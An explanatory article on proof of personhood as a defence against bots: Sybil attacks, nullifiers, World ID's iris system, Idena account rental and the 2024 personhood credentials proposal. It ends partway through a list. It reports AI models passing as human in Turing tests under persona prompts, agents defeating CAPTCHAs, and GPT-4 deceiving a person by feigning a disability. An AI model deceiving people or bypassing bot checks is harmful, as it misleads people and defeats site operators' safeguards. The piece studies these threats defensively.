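# Proof of personhood as a defense against AI bots that pass as people

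## Why websites want proof that a user is a unique human

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real human controls an online account and that no other verified account belongs to the same person. Ideally, it does not reveal who that person is. Researchers worked on the idea for years for use in online voting and cryptocurrencies, where one participant with many accounts can outvote everyone else. More recently, advocates have argued that websites need it because AI programs can write and act like people, which leaves operators unsure who or what is signing up. The best-known system is World ID, whose strongest form requires an iris scan. A 2024 proposal for "personhood credentials" does not prescribe a method of checking.

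The definition requires that the user is human and has not already registered. A user can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a restaurant owner who opens forty accounts to post forty glowing reviews is human but has registered more than once. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that many sites show before a sign-up or login, tests only whether the user is human. A passport can establish both, but it reveals the user's name. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, describes the goal as a list of cryptographic keys to which each human can add only one key and bots can add none.

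Personhood in this sense is a much narrower concept than identity. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) describes identity as the attributes that tell people apart, such as name, nationality or wealth. A fair vote should ignore all of these and only needs to ensure that each person votes once.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or benefits meant for separate people. The term comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which deals with peer-to-peer networks. Such networks keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single cheat can destroy it. If one machine poses as all the strangers, it holds every copy, and its owner can destroy the file.

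Douceur asked how a computer could establish that two unfamiliar participants are distinct. Without a trusted agency, it has to test newcomers itself or rely on participants it has already accepted to vouch for them, and both methods let some fake identities through.

A system can test each newcomer with a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a computational puzzle with a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can present ρ identities (rounded down). For example, someone with 500 times the computing power of the weakest phone allowed can pass as 500 users. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass it under one name and then reuse the same machine to pass under another, without limit.

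Vouching works no better. If *q* accepted identities can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, an attacker who gets *q* false identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. If honest participants do not coordinate the timing of their checks, even a weak attacker with one machine can obtain *C*/*q* identities, where *C* is the number of honest participants. With 10,000 honest participants and a threshold of ten vouchers, that allows 1,000 fakes.

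Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a "logically centralized authority" that certifies identities, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and validate one another at the same time. No large network meets those conditions. The authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a network that tells its users apart by internet address depends on the body that coordinates address allocation.

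Douceur's proof concerns computers, but humans do have one resource in equal measure, since each person has one body that can be in only one place at a time. Ford's "pseudonym parties" rely on this. Attendees gather in a closed space before a common deadline, and organizers scan one anonymous code per person as they leave. This comes close to satisfying both of Douceur's exceptions, but it requires people around the world to turn up at the same time, which is 3 a.m. for some of them, and participants elsewhere still need assurance that corrupt organizers did not fake an event. Most designs instead accept an authority, called the issuer, that checks a person and gives out the credential.

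### Keys, zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers

An issuer can check people once without being able to watch them afterwards. Suppose a town forum holds a poll with one vote per resident. Ana's phone generates a private key, which is a long secret number, and computes a public key from it. Working out the private key from the public key is infeasible. Ana goes to the town hall, where a clerk checks that she is a resident who has not enrolled before and adds her public key to a published list of 8,000 keys.

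To vote, Ana sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Her statement is that she holds the private key to one of the 8,000 public keys on the list. The forum's operator can verify this without learning which resident is voting. If she signed her ballot with her private key instead, anybody could check the signature against her public key, but the operator would see which key voted, and the clerk knows whose key it is.

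This creates a new problem, because Ana could vote again and look like a fresh voter. The remedy is a nullifier, a code derived from a credential that lets one service spot repeat use without learning who the user is. In a simple form:

nullifier = H(private key, name of the site)

H is a hash function. It always turns the same inputs into the same fixed-length code, and nobody can feasibly work out the inputs from the code. Ana's proof also shows that she computed the code correctly, so she cannot invent one. If she votes twice, the forum's software receives the same code again and rejects the second ballot. On a petition site the name is different, so her code is too, and the two operators find no match when they compare records.

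The nullifier must depend on both the site and the user's private key. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that a nullifier that does not depend on the site either identifies the user across sites or limits the user to one site per period. If the formula used the public key instead, the clerk could calculate everybody's code and look up Ana's vote. With the right inputs, the system has unlinkability, meaning that services and issuers cannot connect a person's uses of a credential even by pooling their records.

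The mathematics guarantees one vote per key, but the system relies entirely on the clerk to list only one key per resident. A clerk who takes a bribe and lists fifty keys for a friend gives that friend fifty valid votes.

### The argument from AI

Buterin's essay and Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, supply most of the case that AI makes such systems necessary. It runs as follows:

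1. AI systems pass as human online.
2. Operators therefore cannot reliably tell bots from people by behavior or content.
3. The barriers that remain (payment, legal identity, closed communities) cost too much in access or privacy.
4. Online services therefore need an anonymous proof that each user is a unique human.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Step 3 combines an empirical claim about how many people a fee shuts out with a value judgment that this is too many. Step 4 depends on another value judgment, that anonymity deserves protection even though deceivers also use it, and on the practical assumption that somebody can run such a system with fewer drawbacks than the barriers it replaces.

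Adler and colleagues argue that online deception used to need human labor, which limited its volume and quality. Cheap AI removes that limit, so it would make deception a bigger problem even if it imitated people no better than a human con artist does.

### Can people still recognize a machine?

The best evidence on whether AI can pass as human in conversation comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In each game, an interrogator chatted by text with a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then had to pick the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Some models received a "persona" prompt, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experiment also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check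 that the interrogators were paying attention. A later replication with 205 online workers used fifteen-minute conversations.

| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
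| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

A figure of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the AI from the human. At 73%, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human far more often than they chose the actual human. Interrogators who were familiar with chatbots were no more accurate than the others. Those who typed something strange or tried a standard trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, tended to be more accurate, but few people did either.

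The persona prompt made most of the difference, but this matters little for the argument because anyone running deceptive accounts can write one. The interrogators' situation matters more. They were laypeople with nothing at stake, and Jones and Bergen suggest that experts, incentives or conversations lasting hours might change the results. However, the interrogators knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine, a warning that people on an ordinary forum don't get.

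*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) found a similar result for written profiles several years earlier. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. They were right 50 to 52% of the time in the three main experiments. Accuracy was 51.6% when participants in the dating experiment were paid for correct answers, and 51.2% when those in the professional one got immediate feedback. Participants relied on misleading cues. They tended to take grammatical problems as a sign of AI, for example, although profiles with such problems were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. When the researchers selected AI profiles to suit these habits, participants rated them human 65.7% of the time, against 51.7% for profiles that humans had written.

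The models in that study are long obsolete, and their text did contain traces of AI authorship. A crude rule that flagged profiles which other readers had called nonsensical or repetitive reached 58.8%. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, a comparison of Japanese writing by humans and by seven newer language models, also reports that participants were unreliable, while stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, could identify the machine text. Detection software may therefore work even where human readers fail. But a text's origin does not establish who controls the account, because many real people use AI to translate or polish what they post.

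### The failure of CAPTCHAs

The evidence against the old methods is stronger on behavior. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) set up their own protected web pages and sent the challenges to seven commercial solver services, testing each service 100 times on every challenge type it supported. All seven passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the checkbox and image grid, in every trial. The services charged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solutions.

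The services did much worse on reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the visitor's browser and session instead of showing a puzzle. They averaged 23%, and the best reached 63%. reCAPTCHA v3 is the more common defense today. Ousat and colleagues found one of the four major products on 35,786 sites, and about two thirds of those sites used v3.

In further tests, AI agents that Google's silent checks had rejected got through without retraining once they ran in a genuine Chrome browser with an established Google account. For the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2, a genuine browser with a new account was not enough. Google's checks seem to depend more on a long-lived account than on human behavior, and an attacker can acquire such an account and reuse it.

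General-purpose agents working alone are less consistent. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70%, and the weakest, Qwen-Max, 9%. Success fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the software also required a plausible record of clicks and drags. The models date from early 2026, so these scores will soon be outdated. Even now, the scores give website operators little reason to feel safe, because an attacker needs only one working method and can buy one from a solver service.

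Better puzzles would not solve this problem, because people can be hired to solve them. Porcelli notes that by 2010 a market already sold human labor for solving CAPTCHAs at as little as one dollar per thousand. The same worker can solve a thousand CAPTCHAs, so passing one doesn't show that a user is unique.

### How much traffic is automated, and how much of it deceives

Advocates often cite the volume of bot traffic. Porcelli quotes a report by the security company Thales that estimates automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, and figures from the network company Cloudflare that attribute 47% of requests for web pages to humans. Both companies sell defenses against bots, though their estimates agree fairly well.

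These numbers count requests, so a search engine's crawler can add a million to the total without pretending to be a person. Ousat and colleagues describe much automation as legitimate, including crawlers, monitoring tools and assistants that act for a user. They also cite a seven-month measurement in which 57% of the observed bots were plainly malicious, but that category included bots that probed sites for security flaws, which they can do without passing as human. The bot share of traffic shows that an operator cannot assume each visit comes from a person. It does not show how many accounts are fake people, and the argument for proof of personhood depends on that number.

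### What the other barriers cost

A website operator who can no longer tell people from bots by their behavior can charge visitors, require legal identification, or admit only people whom existing members know. Charging is like the resource tests Douceur analyzed, with money in place of computing power, so someone who can pay the fee a thousand times can get a thousand accounts. Buterin observes that a price high enough to keep attackers out can also be too high for legitimate users on low incomes. Ford rejects phone and credit card numbers as stand-ins for a person because anyone with money can get more of them.

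Legal identity is better at establishing uniqueness but worst for privacy. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions overwhelmed by fake accounts will adopt it anyway and end up tying people's legal names to complete records of their online activity. Buterin adds that governments can easily attack a system that relies on documents they issue. Closed communities avoid both problems but shut out newcomers who don't know a member.

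These drawbacks matter more for some services than for others. A bank has to know its customers' names anyway, and a subscription newspaper loses little by charging. The argument for proof of personhood is strongest for services that are free, open to strangers and dependent on counting each person once, such as polls, petitions and giveaways. Even for these services, someone could accept the evidence and still reject the conclusion. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that some defenders of free expression see some deception as a consequence of anonymity and would rather accept it than build any new credential.

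The credential also would not certify what its holder posts. Porcelli, who favors such a system, concedes that a machine may have written a page that a verified person vouches for.

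## 2023: Worldcoin's iris scans and Buterin's assessment

Worldcoin, renamed World in 2024, is an attempt to enroll everyone on Earth with a single issuer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, founded it with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. OpenAI Forum's *Worldcoin Creating a New Identity and Financial Network* describes the aim as a global identity and financial network that everyone owns. Blania also runs Tools for Humanity, the company that developed the Orb.

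According to *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Worldcoin's founders expected AI to create great wealth, but also to eliminate many jobs and make humans almost impossible to tell from bots. They proposed combining proof of personhood with a universal basic income, a regular payment to every person. Without the proof, someone with a thousand accounts could collect a thousand payments. *Humanness in the Age of AI*, a post on the project's own blog, argues that special hardware is needed because AI can now generate any digital evidence, so the check has to take place in the physical world. The writer Molly White was unconvinced, and joked in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* that the problem the project claimed to solve might change again within a month or two.

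### From an eye to a World ID

Enrollment has five steps:

1. An app on the user's phone generates a private key and a public key.
2. The user visits an Orb, shows it a QR code containing the public key, and looks into the camera.
3. The Orb checks that a live person is present, photographs both irises in infrared light and computes an iris code, a string of bits that describes their texture.
4. The system compares this code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier.
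5. If none is too similar, the public key goes onto a list on the Ethereum blockchain.

According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, which reproduces part of the project's white paper, Worldcoin uses the iris code only for the comparison in step 4. After that, the phone proves in zero knowledge that it holds the private key to one of the listed public keys, as Ana's phone did in the town poll. Someone who scans the user's eyes again cannot find out what the user has done with the World ID.

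WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another part of the white paper, explains how software turns a photograph of an eye into a code for the comparison. The software locates the iris, ignores the parts that eyelids or lashes cover, unrolls the ring into a rectangle and runs filters over it. At each point on a grid, the filters produce one bit for lines and one for edges. An ordinary hash function would not work, because two photographs of the same eye always differ slightly and would produce unrelated codes.

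To compare two codes, the system calculates the share of bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. This is generally below 0.3 for two images of the same eye and averages 0.5 for different eyes, or 0.45 after the software tries several rotations to allow for a tilted head. The system treats any pair below a threshold between these values as the same eye.

### Where the iris codes are stored

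In 2023, Tools for Humanity made these comparisons on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. Buterin thought stored iris codes were private enough but sketched a stricter design that would keep them in a multi-party computation system, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see. Only Orbs could query the system, at a limited rate.

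In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the codes into a multi-party computation system and deleted the old system. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The Orb splits each number in the code into random-looking shares and sends them to three parties. In a simplified version that uses single digits and keeps only the last digit of any sum, 7 could become 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17. Nobody can learn anything about the 7 from a single share.

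The parties can add shares without communicating, but multiplication requires them to exchange data, which is slow for codes of 12,800 bits. Bloemen and colleagues therefore rewrite the comparison of two codes *a* and *b*:

number of differing bits = Σaᵢ + Σbᵢ − 2Σaᵢbᵢ

Only the last term involves multiplication, and their protocol computes that whole sum with no more communication than a single multiplication needs. For a database of a million codes, this cuts the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The design assumes that most of the parties are honest, so two of the three could collude to defeat it.

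A revised system followed in 2025, operated by the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a center at UC Berkeley. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of its computers. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), the new version also keeps the Hamming distances hidden during the check.

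The split storage matches what Buterin described, but splitting the data does not limit the rate of queries. Anyone who controls an accepted Orb and can scan a person's eyes could still learn whether that person has enrolled. Users also have to trust the Orb itself. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) states that the Orb photographs the face and eyes and generates the iris code before the multi-party system anonymizes it. In a statement quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the company says the Orb then sends the data to the user's phone and deletes its own copy.

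Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that data derived from the iris still exists somewhere and that thieves could steal it. Under the split design, they would have to break into more than one organization. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, that the damage would be limited as long as an iris code cannot unlock money. However, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman point out in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that a thief who had iris data and could fool the Orb might get the victim's World ID reissued.

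### How often the system rejects the wrong person

A false match occurs when the codes of two different people are so similar that the system treats them as one person and rejects the second. If the chance of this is *p* per comparison and *N* people have already enrolled, a newcomer passes every comparison with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ and is wrongly rejected with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

World had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Taceo Network enables private shared state for hosting sensitive parts of workflow*. The first two rates below are illustrative, and the third comes from World's white paper.

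| False-match rate per comparison | Newcomer's risk with 18 million enrolled | Newcomer's risk with 1 billion enrolled | Total wrongly rejected by the time 18 million apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.8% | 63% | about 161,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.002% | 0.1% | about 160 |
| 1 in 40 trillion (published) | 0.00005% | 0.0025% | about 4 |

Trying again may not help somebody whom the system has wrongly rejected, since the same eyes are likely to produce the same match.

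The project's developers compared 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and found no errors, but the published rate is much lower than a test of this size could confirm. Even if every pair had been an independent comparison of different eyes, the result would only rule out rates above roughly one in 800,000. The published rate seems to come from a statistical model. The white paper gives the chance that two different eyes differ in less than 38% of their bits as 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and squaring this number, as if a person's two eyes were independent, gives about one in 39 trillion. The white paper also calls for larger and more diverse datasets.

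A system can reject a newcomer if either eye matches someone already enrolled, or only if both eyes do. The white paper cites an NEC algorithm that has a false-match rate of one in 100 million per eye and fails to recognize the same eye 4.5% of the time. With 18 million people enrolled, and assuming independent errors, a one-eye rule would wrongly reject about 30% of newcomers. A two-eye rule would wrongly reject almost none, but about 9% of people who tried to enroll twice would succeed, compared with 0.2% under the one-eye rule. The white paper concludes that enrolling billions of people requires the two-eye rule.

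Faces are much less suitable than irises. *Iris Entropy Capacity* gives one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good benchmark for face recognition. That rate is adequate for unlocking a phone, which compares the user with one stored face. But a uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so at the same rate it would wrongly reject 63% of newcomers once 1,000 people had enrolled.

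### Buterin's four risks

In an essay published on July 24, 2023, Buterin attributes the argument from AI to Worldcoin. His own case would hold even if bots were easy to spot. He wants online communities to be able to vote and share resources, and he argues that if one person can pretend to be ten thousand, control will go either to the richest participants, who can afford the most accounts, or to a central authority that checks passports.

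*What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* names four risks in Worldcoin's design. The first is privacy, since the iris codes show who has enrolled and might reveal sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. Buterin considers this leak small compared with what street cameras collect. The second is accessibility, because in 2023 there were only a few hundred Orbs in the world.

Centralization worried Buterin more. Tools for Humanity was the only manufacturer, and outsiders could not verify that an Orb had no backdoor. Whoever controlled a backdoor could create any number of fake identities. Adding manufacturers would reduce the dependence on one company but would let a single dishonest manufacturer flood the system with fake identities. Buterin supported regular inspections of Orbs and a way to tell which Orb issued a World ID, so that the community could cancel the IDs issued by a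 bad Orb.

The fourth risk is security. Hackers could steal keys from phones, criminals might one day print artificial eyes that fool an Orb, and people could sell their IDs or be forced to give them up.

### Alternatives to the Orb

Several smaller projects already verified people without special hardware. In Proof of Humanity, applicants upload a video of themselves and pay a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Anyone can then challenge the video before an online court, and an applicant who loses forfeits the deposit. BrightID holds video calls in which participants verify one another. Circles relies on vouching alone and keeps no global list of members, so whether a person counts as verified depends on who is asking. Idena requires everyone to solve puzzles at the same time, which makes it hard for one person to take part twice.

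Buterin sorts such systems by what they rely on. Social-graph systems use vouching, while biometric systems measure a physical or behavioral trait with either ordinary devices or special hardware. Many projects mix the two. He rates the three approaches as follows:

| Approach | Privacy | Ease of access and growth | Resistance to central control | Protection from fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
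| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
| Biometrics on ordinary hardware | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

These scores are one informed observer's judgments. Social graphs score low on privacy because vouching exposes who knows whom. Vouching also favors well-connected people, who can persuade friends to vouch for several identities, and excludes people who don't know any members. But a social graph can give a newcomer a partial score, whereas a biometric system that makes a mistake shuts the person out completely.

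Buterin proposes combining special hardware with vouching. The hardware would enroll the first tens of millions of people, who could then vouch for others, and enrollment would rely more on vouching as its algorithms improved. World has nearly 18 million users, which is close to that initial number.

Buterin estimated that biometric checks on ordinary hardware would keep out fakes for perhaps one or two more years, a period that ended in July 2025. Services still use such checks, and World itself has added one called Selfie Check, but their continued use does not show that they still keep out fakes. Image recognition was already a concern for puzzle-based tests in August 2022, when Idena's developers began adding noise to their puzzle images to hinder it.

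### Selling, renting and coercion

According to Buterin, neither Worldcoin nor Proof of Humanity was seeing many deepfake attacks in 2023, because hiring real people was cheaper. An applicant shows the Orb a QR code containing a public key, which can belong to somebody else. Most people had never heard of proof of personhood, and Buterin expected that they would accept $30 to show a stranger's QR code and have their eyes scanned. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese websites offered Worldcoin credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30.

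Buterin's remedy is to let people re-register, which cancels the old ID. A buyer then has little reason to pay much, because the seller can return to an Orb the next day. This works only if sellers know about the option and have an Orb nearby, and a buyer could still threaten them. A basic income would help by giving people a reason to reclaim their IDs.

Re-registration does not prevent rental, because someone who rents an ID for one afternoon's vote does not care whether the owner cancels it a week later. Renting out a share of a basic income does little harm, since the fair price is the value of that share, but renting out votes is more harmful. MACI lets voters secretly replace a vote they have cast, so a buyer can never be sure that the vote they paid for will stand. MACI fails if the buyer has controlled the key since registration. Buterin suggests running whole applications inside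 a multi-party computation, or having four randomly chosen local participants supervise each registration.

Governments can use more force than a buyer can. Officials could scan travelers at the border, register them under keys the state holds, and ban independent Orbs so that nobody can re-register. Buterin doubts any design can prevent this, but he thinks designers can make it easier to detect, for example by requiring applicants to say aloud that they know they are allowed to re-register.

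### What happened on Idena

The best evidence on rental comes from Idena. Ohlhaver and colleagues studied its records from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, and one of those two is a founder, although the findings are unfavorable to the original design.

Idena users had to verify themselves again every one to three weeks by solving six picture puzzles in two minutes, a test that bots failed. Idena paid users in tokens and locked 20% of their earnings in the account. Someone who sold an account could still withdraw the locked tokens, and doing so destroyed the account's verified status, so people had little reason to buy accounts.

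Operators instead paid people to solve the puzzles, but kept the private keys and collected the rewards themselves. An account typically earned $2 to $14 per round for at most half an hour's work, while Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. Some operators argued that they provided a service, since earning the full rewards meant keeping a computer running continuously.

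In March 2021 the community tried to make these pools visible by letting accounts join one officially. A pool of *a* accounts then needed one computer instead of *a*. If each account earns a reward *r* and costs *t* in puzzle solving, and each computer costs *n* to run, the pool's profit rose from *a*(*r* − *t* − *n*) to *a*(*r* − *t*) − *n*. Larger pools gained the most. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while independent accounts shrank from 62% to 27%.

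Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same moment or one directly after another, and for money that flowed to the operator and never came back. All 31 pools showed signs that someone other than the participants had access to the keys. After grouping pools with financial ties, the researchers counted 23 operators, who controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

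These records show who could use the keys, but not what people understood or agreed to. The researchers infer that most participants were "puppets" because they found no advertising for key-holding services and no complaints from customers. Two operators with about 14% of accounts confirmed that they paid people to solve the puzzles. Some participants may have been content with the arrangement, but the accounts no longer represented independent people.

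The operators captured a smaller share of Idena's votes, because each pool had only one vote. In May 2022 the independent accounts still held about 89% of the voting power. This limit worked only because the pools had registered openly.

Unlike Idena, World doesn't require users to prove themselves every few weeks, so an operator who has obtained a user's key needs no further cooperation from that person. On Idena, account rental spread after the designers made selling accounts unattractive. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore warn that a market in stolen or purchased accounts may be an early stage, and that rental may replace it once a system blocks sales. If they are right, re-registration would move World's black market from sales to rental.

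### Buterin's 2025 warning

In June 2025 Buterin returned to the subject in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, which considers systems that issue exactly one ID per person and hide it with zero-knowledge proofs. He worries that services will allow only one account per ID. People who now keep a professional account apart from an anonymous one would then have to do everything under a single identity. If a government or employer forced someone to hand over their private key, the cryptography would not help, because the key would reveal all of that person's accounts.

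In his 2023 essay, Buterin had already suggested letting people hold several accounts at a steeply rising cost, such as $*N*² for *N* accounts. In 2025 he put more emphasis on having many issuers, with none so dominant that its ID becomes the only one that matters.

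## 2024: The proposal for personhood credentials

In August 2024, a year after Buterin's essay, 32 researchers proposed a more general version of the idea. Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Shrey Jain of Microsoft led the work, with co-authors from digital-identity companies, nonprofits, and universities including Oxford and MIT. They define a personhood credential as a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing anything else about them. The definition also limits each person to one credential per issuer.

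Adler and colleagues do not endorse any design. Unlike World ID, a personhood credential requires neither biometrics nor a worldwide system. A US state could offer one to everyone with a tax number, for example. The co-authors disagreed about whether identity documents, biometrics or vouching would be the best basis for a credential. They thank a contributor from Tools for Humanity and disclose the company's link to OpenAI through Sam Altman, but state that the paper does not endorse World ID.

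The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials cites two trends. AI-run accounts are becoming harder to distinguish from people, because AI can describe human experiences, generate faces and voices for video calls, and browse websites as a user would. Deception is also becoming easier to scale, as AI prices fall and developers release models that anyone can run without supervision. The credentials are meant to counter both trends by being available only to people and limiting how many each person can get.

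Software that detects AI-written content would solve only part of the problem. Adler and colleagues give the example of a network of AI-run accounts that reposts real people's messages to push a political agenda. The software would not catch these accounts because humans wrote the messages.

### Enrollment and use

A system has to meet two requirements. Under the credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and either makes it expire or regularly checks that the original holder still has it. Unlinkable pseudonymity combines unlinkability with a separate pseudonym for each user at every service. In one possible implementation, the process runs as follows:

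1. The applicant gives the issuer some evidence of being a real person, such as an identity document, a biometric measurement or the word of existing members.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not enrolled before. If it relies on passports, it can record that somebody has used a passport number without recording which credential that person received.
3. The issuer lists the applicant's public key, and the user later signs up at a website with a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier, as Ana did in the town poll.
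4. The site counts how often it has seen this nullifier and opens an account if the user is below its limit. The limit can be one account or, say, three.

The nullifier also makes suspensions harder to evade, because a suspended user can't simply come back with a new email address.

Lost phones create a conflict between the two requirements. If the issuer keeps no link between a person and a credential, it cannot tell which credential to cancel, and a replacement would leave two in circulation. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or a short expiry period so that the user can wait for the next renewal. But frequent renewal can weaken suspensions. If the user gets a new private key each time, the simple formula for the nullifier produces a new code on every site, so a suspended user looks like a newcomer. To make suspensions last, the system has to carry a secret over from the old credential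 to the new one.

### Why several issuers

If issuers set no limit on credentials per person, a credential proves only that its holder is human. Sites then cannot cap accounts per person, but issuers need to store very little data and none has much power. A single issuer that gives each person one credential allows the tightest cap on accounts, but people who distrust that issuer must accept it or go without a credential, and anyone who loses the credential cannot turn to another issuer.

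Adler and colleagues prefer a middle course, in which several issuers each give one credential per person. Porcelli derives a bound for a related design that applies here too. If a site accepts *n* issuers and allows *k*ᵢ accounts for each credential from issuer *i*, then:

accounts per person ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ

The bound holds only if every accepted issuer is honest and never enrolls anyone twice. A site can lower the actual number below the bound by choosing issuers with different eligibility rules, such as two states that each enroll only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check whether an applicant has already used it with another issuer, although some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid the other.

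This compromise works better against spam than in a vote. A few members with three accounts each make little difference to a forum. In a poll, however, a person with credentials from three issuers gets three votes, while someone who qualifies for only one credential gets one. An accurate poll needs either a single issuer or issuers that cooperate to remove duplicates, and both options bring back some of the central control the compromise was meant to avoid.

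### What 10,000 accounts would cost

Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 accounts on one site and can buy credentials for $30 each, the price alleged for Worldcoin credentials in 2023.

| The site's rule | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted issuer, one account per credential | 10,000 | $300,000 |
| Three accepted issuers, one account per credential | 3,334 | $300,000 |
| One accepted issuer, three accounts per credential | 3,334 | $100,020 |

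Accepting more issuers reduces the number of people the attacker has to recruit, but not the number of credentials to buy. The attacker may still save some recruiting effort, and people might sell three credentials at a discount. Allowing more accounts per credential means the attacker has to buy fewer credentials.

In all three cases the attack costs far more than it does today. Commercial services would solve 10,000 CAPTCHAs for $1 to $50. In 2017, bots sent a US regulator nearly 18 million comments on net neutrality. At one comment per credential and $30 per credential, that campaign would have cost about $540 million, if the attacker could have found that many people. But a government or a large fraud ring could afford $300,000, and renting credentials may be cheaper than buying them.

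The limit does not control what people do with their accounts. A verified person can post AI-written text all day, or hand a dating profile to an AI agent that runs a romance scam. Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that a scammer with one profile does less damage than one with hundreds. To enforce a ban on such handovers, a site would have to look for suspicious behavior, such as an account that is active at all hours, which is the kind of detection the credential was supposed to make less necessary.

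Oskar van Deventer (2024), writing on a mailing list for developers of digital credentials, describes a "PHC farm", in which people authenticate on behalf of an AI. He asks whether a limit of, say, ten uses per day would help, and how anyone could enforce it. With that limit, a farm would need 1,000 people for 10,000 uses a day, which is expensive but not impossible.

### Can AI get around the checks?

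Adler and colleagues believed that AI could not pass as a person offline or defeat advanced cryptography, and their proposal relies on both limits. Co-author Tobin South told MIT News that AIs can't turn up at the DMV, which issues US driver's licenses, and that even the most sophisticated ones can't break cryptography.

The claim about offline life is still true if the applicant has to appear in person. But Adler and colleagues also allow enrollment with a passport, reasoning that its holder must once have gone through an in-person check. A remote issuer has to establish that the passport is genuine and that it belongs to the applicant. The issuer can use signed data on the passport's chip to confirm that it is genuine, so this part of the check depends on cryptography. Ownership is harder to establish, because the usual test is a selfie or a video call, and Adler and colleagues warn that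 AI can fake both.

An AI also doesn't need a body if it can persuade or pay somebody to go to the office. Adler and colleagues mention a test in which GPT-4 got a human to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a disability. Someone who enrolls a stranger's key for $30 may never learn whether a person or a program arranged the payment.

The claim about cryptography has held up less well. Adler and colleagues explained in 2024 that cryptography relies on hard mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, and that neither humans nor AI had an efficient method for solving some of them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not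 an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) interprets the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

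Neither company named an algorithm, so the announcement does not show that any personhood system is broken. Several do rely on cryptography that is not post-quantum:

- Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous web tokens that Porcelli wants to use for proof of personhood, relies on blind RSA signatures, with which an issuer signs a token without seeing it.
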